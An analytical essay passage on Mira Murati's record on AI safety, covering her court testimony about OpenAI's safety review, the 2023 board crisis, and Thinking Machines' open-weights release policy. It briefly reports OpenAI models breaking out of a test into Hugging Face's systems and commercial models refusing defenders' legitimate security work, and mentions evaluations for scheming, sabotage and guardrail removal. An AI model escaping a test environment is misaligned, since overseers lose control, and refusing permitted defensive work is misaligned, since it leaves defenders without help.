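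The signers answered Bender's complaint more directly than the charge of marketing. In the press release, Hendrycks said that governments and industry had to deal with misinformation and malicious use and also "seriously confront" the threat to human existence. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who might have been expected to worry about AI crowding out climate change, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might tackle one of these problems in time. Murati came closest to answering the marketing charge a year later, when she told Kara Swisher that it was "overly cynical" to think OpenAI's leaders warned of doom for money.

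The marketing theory doesn't explain the whole list of signatories well. Hinton had just left Google and was free to criticize the industry, and a climate campaigner or a professor of constitutional law had no AI product to sell. The theory is harder to dismiss for executives, who gained a reputation for candor and took on no obligations. Murati may still have been sincere, since people often say things that are both convenient and true. But a signature that committed her to nothing is weak evidence of how much caution she would accept when caution required sacrifices. Her conduct inside the company is better evidence, and some of it came out in court.

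### What Murati told the board

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had fired Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four directors had signed the decision the day before: Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They made Murati interim chief executive. Within days they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and then Altman returned.

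Much of the detail comes from Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI. On May 6, 2026, the federal court in Oakland, California, played Murati's recorded testimony. Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest, and Murati by then ran a competitor of OpenAI. An advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whose account was right.

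Murati testified that her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she said he was "creating chaos" and was sometimes deceptive. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she blamed Musk for the chaos, but this is almost certainly a slip, since Musk had left OpenAI's board before she joined the company. When lawyers asked whether she had found Altman candid by the fall of 2023, she answered "Not always", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (2026).

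It is less clear how much of this she told the directors at the time. According to Fortune (2024), The New York Times reported that she had complained to the board about Altman's management before the firing, and she denied it. In June 2026, however, she said that "when the board asked me for feedback, I shared feedback", and that she stood by it. Her two statements are consistent only if the denial meant just that she hadn't gone to the board uninvited.

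Other evidence suggests that she contributed a good deal. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that, by some accounts, she gave Sutskever screenshots, records of text messages and allegations about Altman's earlier job running the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Sutskever then took his concerns to the board in a 52-page memo. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the directors had added significantly to their own worries about deceit, resistance to oversight and manipulation of the board.

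Murati's fullest list of complaints in her own words dates from September 2022, and she apparently gave it to Altman himself. In the passages Field quotes, she objected to "constant panic around our projects, people, goals" and to constant pressure to change priorities. She described a target of $100 million in revenue and Altman's view that "it didn't matter how we got to this number". She asked him to bring his concerns straight to her and to inform himself before proposing changes. These are the complaints of an executive whose boss keeps bypassing her. None of the quoted complaints is about dangerous models, although a company that rushes everything for revenue will probably find it harder to test carefully.

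### The safety review

One episode in the testimony directly concerns safety. OpenAI had a deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through it. She checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, who later signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047. She said his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

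A lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, and she answered "No." Her answer is strong evidence that she thought his statement was false, but weaker evidence that he meant to deceive her. He could have misunderstood Kwon, and she herself called the difference between the two men's accounts "misalignment".

The court reporting does not establish that Murati told the directors about this episode before they fired Altman. The directors' concerns included safety processes, according to Field, so she or Sutskever may have raised it, but the directors also had other sources. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the deployment of GPT-4 in India as a separate red flag for the board, and the complaints from Murati and Sutskever as being about Altman's management style.

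Murati also testified that her criticism was "completely management related" and that she had been asking Altman to "lead with clarity, and not undermine my ability to do my job". That seems right for the shifting priorities and the executives set against each other, but management and safety are hard to separate in the case of the safety review. A review board can only catch a dangerous model if someone sends it the model, and that depends on executives telling each other the truth about the rules. She may have experienced this as another case of a boss undermining her, but whether OpenAI would follow its own safety procedure was at stake.

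Her response is the best evidence in the testimony of her own attitude to safety. Given a convenient reason to skip a review, she checked it and chose the slower course. This is her own account, and sending a model through an existing procedure is a modest step. Still, she gave up some speed, whereas signing the extinction statement required her to give up nothing. The decision also concerned routine testing before release, the kind of safety work she had defended in public since 2022. The reported testimony does not mention extinction or loss of control, but lawyers arguing over a broken charitable promise had little reason to ask her about either.

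### Toner's account and Murati's

Toner was scathing about Murati's conduct after the firing. She testified that Murati told the directors she didn't want to serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision, and didn't seem to understand that her own support would have helped to do that. In Toner's view, Murati was trying to tell where the wind was coming from, and "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also called her "remarkably passive" and "totally uninterested" in telling her staff that her conversations with the board had been a significant factor in the decision.

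Calling Murati "passive" is only half right, because although she didn't defend the board, she worked hard to undo its decision. Her name came first on the letter in which more than 750 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and she asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a public show of support. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, she and other executives told the directors in one meeting that the executive team would quit unless they explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. She also exchanged 78 text messages with Altman over 14 hours. In the one that became a meme, "Sam this is very bad", she was telling him how things stood with the board, though out of context it looks like criticism of him.

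In one of those texts, Murati told Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi". So she understood that the board's dispute with him was partly about who should control AGI. In the messages that Field quotes, she reports that concern to Altman but never argues for or against it.

Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she said. She could have reported Altman's faults without wanting him fired overnight. The 2022 document is full of instructions for how he could do better, which suggests that she wanted him to change, or wanted someone to make him change. That doesn't explain why she kept quiet about her own part in his firing while leading the campaign to reverse it. Toner had her own decision to defend,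 but she identified a real gap in Murati's story.

Chang gave Murati a chance to fill that gap on June 4, 2026, in *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter*, a Bloomberg interview. Murati said she had cared most about the mission and the team, and felt clear at each point about what to do. She said that with hindsight she "would have paused more on understanding the transition plan", because the board turned out not to have one and had given little thought to transparency or to bringing the staff along. Chang repeated Toner's line about the wind and asked what would have happened if Murati had acted differently. "I think quite likely OpenAI would have imploded," she answered. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* omitted "quite likely", which makes her sound more certain than she was.

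Her prediction is plausible if the alternative was to do nothing, since most of the staff were threatening to walk out. But Toner was describing another alternative, in which Murati stood by the board and told employees why. Some of them might then have stayed, though nobody can know, and Murati's answer doesn't address that possibility. Her regret is also about how the directors removed Altman. She didn't address whether their reasons were good, although she still stood by feedback that had helped supply them.

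### In private and in public

Judging by the private record, some of Murati's public remarks from 2023 were rosier than her experience. In April she told the Associated Press that people at OpenAI were "intrinsically motivated and mission-aligned" and had been since the beginning. Seven months earlier she had complained in writing that a revenue target seemed to matter more than how the company reached it. In October, when Fortune published her confidence in "the structure of our incentives", she already found the chief executive "not always" candid. After the firing, Mollman (2023), in *Mira Murati is suddenly in charge at OpenAI as interim CEO*, went back to that interview for hints of how she would lead, though her private complaints would have told readers more.

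Executives seldom criticize their bosses in magazines, so the gap is ordinary and isn't hypocrisy. It matters because she offered her own assurance as a reason to trust OpenAI. In June 2024 she told Swisher that "all you need to see is the track record". According to her later testimony, one model in that record went through its safety review because she doubted what Altman told her and checked with Kwon. The public could see that OpenAI had released the model, but not how close OpenAI may have come to skipping the review.

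## Statements since leaving OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

WIRED interviewed Murati in December 2024, a little over two months after she resigned from OpenAI and two months before she unveiled Thinking Machines. She was optimistic about reaching AGI but thought that alignment and governance were lagging behind the technology. She was unusually free to speak because she no longer had to defend OpenAI's record and did not yet have a product of her own, though she was probably already planning the company.

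She then said little in public. Dina (2026), in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*, called a conference interview in June 2026 her first appearance in 18 months. Much of what Thinking Machines has said about risk is in company publications, not in her own words.

### The founding text

Thinking Machines launched in February 2025. In the founding statement on its website, as it appeared in July 2026, the company says it wants to build systems that "work with people collaboratively" instead of "focusing solely" on fully autonomous ones. The wording may have changed since the launch. The word "solely" allows the company to build autonomous systems too.

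Thinking Machines promises an "empirical and iterative approach" to safety that combines research with careful testing in the real world. It commits to preventing misuse of its released models while "maximizing users' freedom", sharing its methods for building safe systems with the industry, and helping outside researchers work on alignment by sharing code, datasets and model specs (documents that set out how a model should behave). It expects methods such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, and monitoring after release to yield lessons for more capable systems. Murati made a similar argument in 2023, when she told Emily Chang that developers should practice on today's dangers.

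Open weights make the first commitment hard to keep, because the company can rely only on steps it took before release to prevent misuse of downloaded copies.

Thinking Machines has taken some action on the third commitment. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* asks outside researchers to study whether filtering a model's training data makes the model less dangerous, and whether safeguards can survive attempts to remove them by further training. The company has been less forthcoming about its own model. It released Inkling, its first open-weights model, in July 2026. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found the model card (the document describing a model and its tests) "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs", and found "almost nothing of interest" in the accompanying description of the training data.

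### Humans in the loop

In May 2026 Murati told WIRED that she expected machines to become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, and that she wanted to keep people in the loop. That phrase could mean that people can stop a system or only that they can watch its progress. She explained what she meant in June, when Chang interviewed her at the Bloomberg Tech conference in San Francisco.

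In *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter*, Murati said that today's chatbots take turns and are "deaf and blind" to the user while they work out an answer. Her company's "interaction models" continuously take in sound, text and video, in 200-millisecond slices, and continuously produce output, so a person can interrupt the model or talk over it, as with a colleague. She called this critical to keeping people involved as AI advances.

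Being able to interrupt a model mainly helps people who can follow its work well enough to see that it is going wrong, and nearly everyone would be unable to follow the work of a superintelligent system. A better interface doesn't solve this problem. Murati had recognized a version of it in 2022, when she told Greylock's audience that having people check a model's output would not scale to more powerful systems.

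Murati told Chang that autonomy was "a very important part" of advancing AI, and complained only that developers had done too little work on human intent. That November, Thinking Machines announced its next generation of models in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), advertising improvements "particularly in long-horizon autonomous work".

Chang asked Murati how much the character of AI's builders matters and whose hand is "on the dial". Murati said character mattered a lot but already got plenty of attention, while institutional design, decision-making, transparency and giving people more say over their own choices got less. She said there didn't have to be "an authority that says, you know, this is safe", or one that gave a "stamp of approval". She thought each person could weigh what worked for them.

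That remark may not be an attack on regulators, though it sounds like one out of context. Chang had asked about the character of AI's leaders, and Murati named no law or agency, so the "authority" could just as easily be a laboratory vouching for its own product. She went on to praise ChatGPT for letting people learn what AI was by using it "versus being told". Still, her words are broad enough to cover a government regulator, and three years earlier she had told the same interviewer that a "trusted authority" to audit AI systems would be very helpful.

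Letting people judge for themselves makes sense when they bear the risk. Someone who finds an AI tutor useless can stop using it. But if hackers shut down a hospital with an AI's help, the patients had no chance to weigh that risk.

Chang then asked whether people should trust Altman. Murati didn't say yes or no, but said that governance "should not hinge on one person" and that "there should be checks and balances", because well-intentioned people also misjudge the consequences of their decisions. Dina reasonably took this as an argument that AI has too few structural checks. But the remedy Murati described was sharing knowledge and tools so that more people could take part, which she said was partly why her company took a "more open approach". She had also said earlier that "plurality is good", meaning a variety of companies building AI in different ways. Checks and balances normally let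 one body stop another, whereas openness and competition only let outsiders inspect a company's work or build an alternative.

### The case for many AIs

By July 2026, Thinking Machines had developed these themes into a full argument in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. The first half draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning fails because useful knowledge is scattered among the people doing the work. A shopkeeper rearranging the shelves, for example, knows things that nobody has written down and that may be out of date next week. Even a cleverer planner would lack this knowledge. The company accepts that AI can advance quickly on its own in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and no information is hidden. Elsewhere, it argues, AI can benefit from scattered knowledge only if AI is itself distributed, with each organization training models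 on what its own people know.

That last step is weak because Hayek was writing about who makes decisions, and a shopkeeper can describe the shop to a model that somebody else trained and still decide how to arrange the shelves. The company answers that prompts change a model's surface while "the deeper habits remain", so users' values have to go into the weights. This may well be true of some habits, but it is an empirical claim, and the essay cites no experiment for it.

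The second half is about power. The company argues that people's values are as scattered as their knowledge, yet a handful of laboratories decide the values of most AI. It says such a center becomes "a locus of power to be captured" however well it is run. The company thinks this gets worse if AI does most valuable work without people, because governments and corporations have looked after people partly out of need for their labor, and would have less reason to without that need. It also objects that each laboratory uses its last model to train the next, which gives everybody the same inherited character. It would rather alignment came from "an ecosystem of AIs" that different people have shaped and that disagree and compete.

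The worry about capture is the best part of the essay. The people running a laboratory can choose admirable values for its model and still lose control of the laboratory, and Murati had seen OpenAI's leadership change hands in a few days of maneuvering. The point about inheritance is more awkward for Thinking Machines. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. Inkling may not have inherited everything from a single parent model, but it still learned partly from one that another central laboratory had shaped.

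Misuse is a bigger problem for the argument. Thinking Machines admits that people who can change a model deeply can also change it for harmful purposes, and quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that with technology it is never possible to "separate the lions from the lambs". It says that safety takes continuous judgment, and that it will pursue research into "safer models without taking away ownership". Until that research succeeds, the owner of a model can still train it to do harm.

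Decentralization deals with some failures much better than others. If ten thousand firms train their own AIs and one gives its model foolish values, that firm loses customers and the rest learn from it. But if the models can help someone make a pathogen, the danger depends on the worst owner, and the good sense of the others doesn't undo the damage. If each owner independently has a one in 100,000 chance of attempting something terrible, the chance that at least one of ten thousand owners tries is about 10%. With a million owners, it is nearly certain. These numbers are invented, but the risk grows with the number of owners unless something limits what a single owner can do.

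Markets, which the company uses as its model, have such limits. A restaurant can serve whatever it likes, but the law forbids it to poison its customers. The essay doesn't propose an equivalent law for AI or discuss loss of control, although an AI trained by its own user could in principle still act against that user.

### When to release the weights

Thinking Machines took misuse more seriously in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which it published on July 31, 2026. It says outright that releasing weights is irreversible. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that, by Anthropic's account, found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Defenders could use such a model to find and fix vulnerabilities first, but attackers could use it to exploit vast numbers of unpatched computers.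 The company concludes that "releasing weights indiscriminately is not a safe path forward".

It proposes two tests. The first is whether the model is safe, which depends on what harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can use it for them, and what happens if someone removes the guardrails. The second is whether the world is ready for it, for instance whether organizations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress. A model that fails the second test might pass after defenses improve.

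Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need capable models to practice on, but that every time access widens, more potential attackers get in too. The company proposes releasing models in stages. It can begin with a monitored service, let customers fine-tune the model on company servers, or vet defenders and give them access. At each step it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It adds that the stages have to move fast, or whatever defenders learn will be out of date.

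This argument extends Murati's earlier case for iterative deployment to publishing model weights, which OpenAI had avoided with GPT-4. She had counted GPT-4's closed weights as a safeguard. The argument is weaker for published weights, because after a company releases them, it can use what it learns to improve only the next model.

For Inkling, the company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It said this comparison was important but "not sufficient", and that it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or how easily it could be customized, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Its own tests covered weapons and hacking, general misuse, and harmful requests paired with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages. Inkling's results were "in line with other open-weight models".

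Four outside organizations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse. Handshake AI looked at risks to vulnerable users, covering suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research looked for loss-of-control behavior such as scheming and sabotage. According to the company's summary, they found no meaningful increase in real-world risk over existing open-weight models or, where safeguards were the relevant comparison, no meaningfully weaker safeguards. The company also fine-tuned the model to bring out the worst it could do. This is probably the most useful test, since anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.

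All this is more than a formality, and Apollo's part shows that the company did consider loss of control. But a standard of added risk depends on which models are already available. If the existing open models are dangerous, a new one can be equally dangerous and pass. Small increases in risk also add up. If each of ten successive models is 5% more useful to an attacker than the one before, no single release looks alarming, yet the tenth is about 63% more useful than the model that preceded the first. The company also judges the results itself, though it wants to release its models. It published the policy after releasing both models discussed in it, Inkling on July 15 and the smaller Inkling-Small on July 30.

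Keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data would be a stronger protection. Safeguards added at the end of training are often easy to remove, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats managing the risks of open-weight models as unfinished technical work. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports that, in joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, removing harmful data could be more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defenses added later, without much loss of performance.

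Thinking Machines is interested in this approach but calls it "an active research question". The company hopes it will reduce dangerous abilities that depend on specialized knowledge, so the approach suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses, but finding a security hole takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

### Inkling 2 Small

The first real test of the July policy was the company's next model, Inkling 2 Small. On November 5 Thinking Machines offered it with closed weights, expressly following the policy, and said it intended to publish the weights the next week, once outside safety testing was complete. Until then, customers could use and fine-tune the model on Tinker, the company's customization service, but couldn't download the results. So the initial closed release was a stage in the policy.

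Inkling 2 Small certainly needed a new assessment. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave the model a score of 31 on its general index, 18 points above Inkling-Small, and reported a rise from 5% to 46% on one test of automated work. According to Artificial Analysis, the model would outrank every other open-weights model from outside China once its weights were released. It could still pass the added-risk test, because attackers can also download Chinese models, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash beat it on several tests in Thinking Machines' own coding comparisons.

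The schedule is harder to reconcile with the spirit of the policy. The company announced a release for the following week while outside testers were still at work, which suggests that it expected them to find nothing serious. It may have had good reason, such as early results. But the monitored stage is supposed to let the company learn from customers' use of the model, and a week is very little time for that.

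### Laws and the business case

No public position by Murati or Thinking Machines has turned up on any federal AI bill, or on California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, two state laws that require large AI developers to publish safety plans. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the proposals of the five most vocal developers, and Thinking Machines is not among them. The company also did not sign the one-page safety agreement that six companies signed at the White House in September. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), the agreement calls for partnerships with outside auditors and sets no penalties. Thinking Machines' absence probably means little, because the signers were all much larger companies.

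Thinking Machines' closest thing to a policy stance is its membership of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia launched on July 27. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) names the company as a founding member and reports that the alliance wants regulatory support for open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Membership doesn't show whether the company wants stricter rules for AI in general. OpenAI is among the more than 270 signers of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models, but Thinking Machines is not.

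The alliance had an example from that same month, when OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it turned to open models it could run itself. This is good evidence that defenders need capable models that will help them, but weaker evidence for giving the weights to everyone, since vetted access to a closed model might have worked as well. Dario Amodei of Anthropic worries that nobody can revoke or update weights after release. Thinking Machines agrees that nobody can, but disagrees with him about how often the risk is worth taking.

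Axios also observes that how a company makes money helps to predict its view of open weights, and Thinking Machines, which sells customization, fits the pattern. In its July essay, the company says that it benefits when customers build on their own advantages, and that customers do best by owning an AI and tailoring it. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026), far too many for an ordinary office computer. Most organizations that want to reshape it will therefore have to rent servers, and Thinking Machines offers Tinker for rent. Decentralized AI could still leave a good deal of business, and some influence, with the company that trained the original model.

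The releases so far provide little evidence of how firmly the company would hold to its policy, because opening the weights suited its business each time. A harder test would be a model that customers were waiting to download but the testers advised keeping closed.
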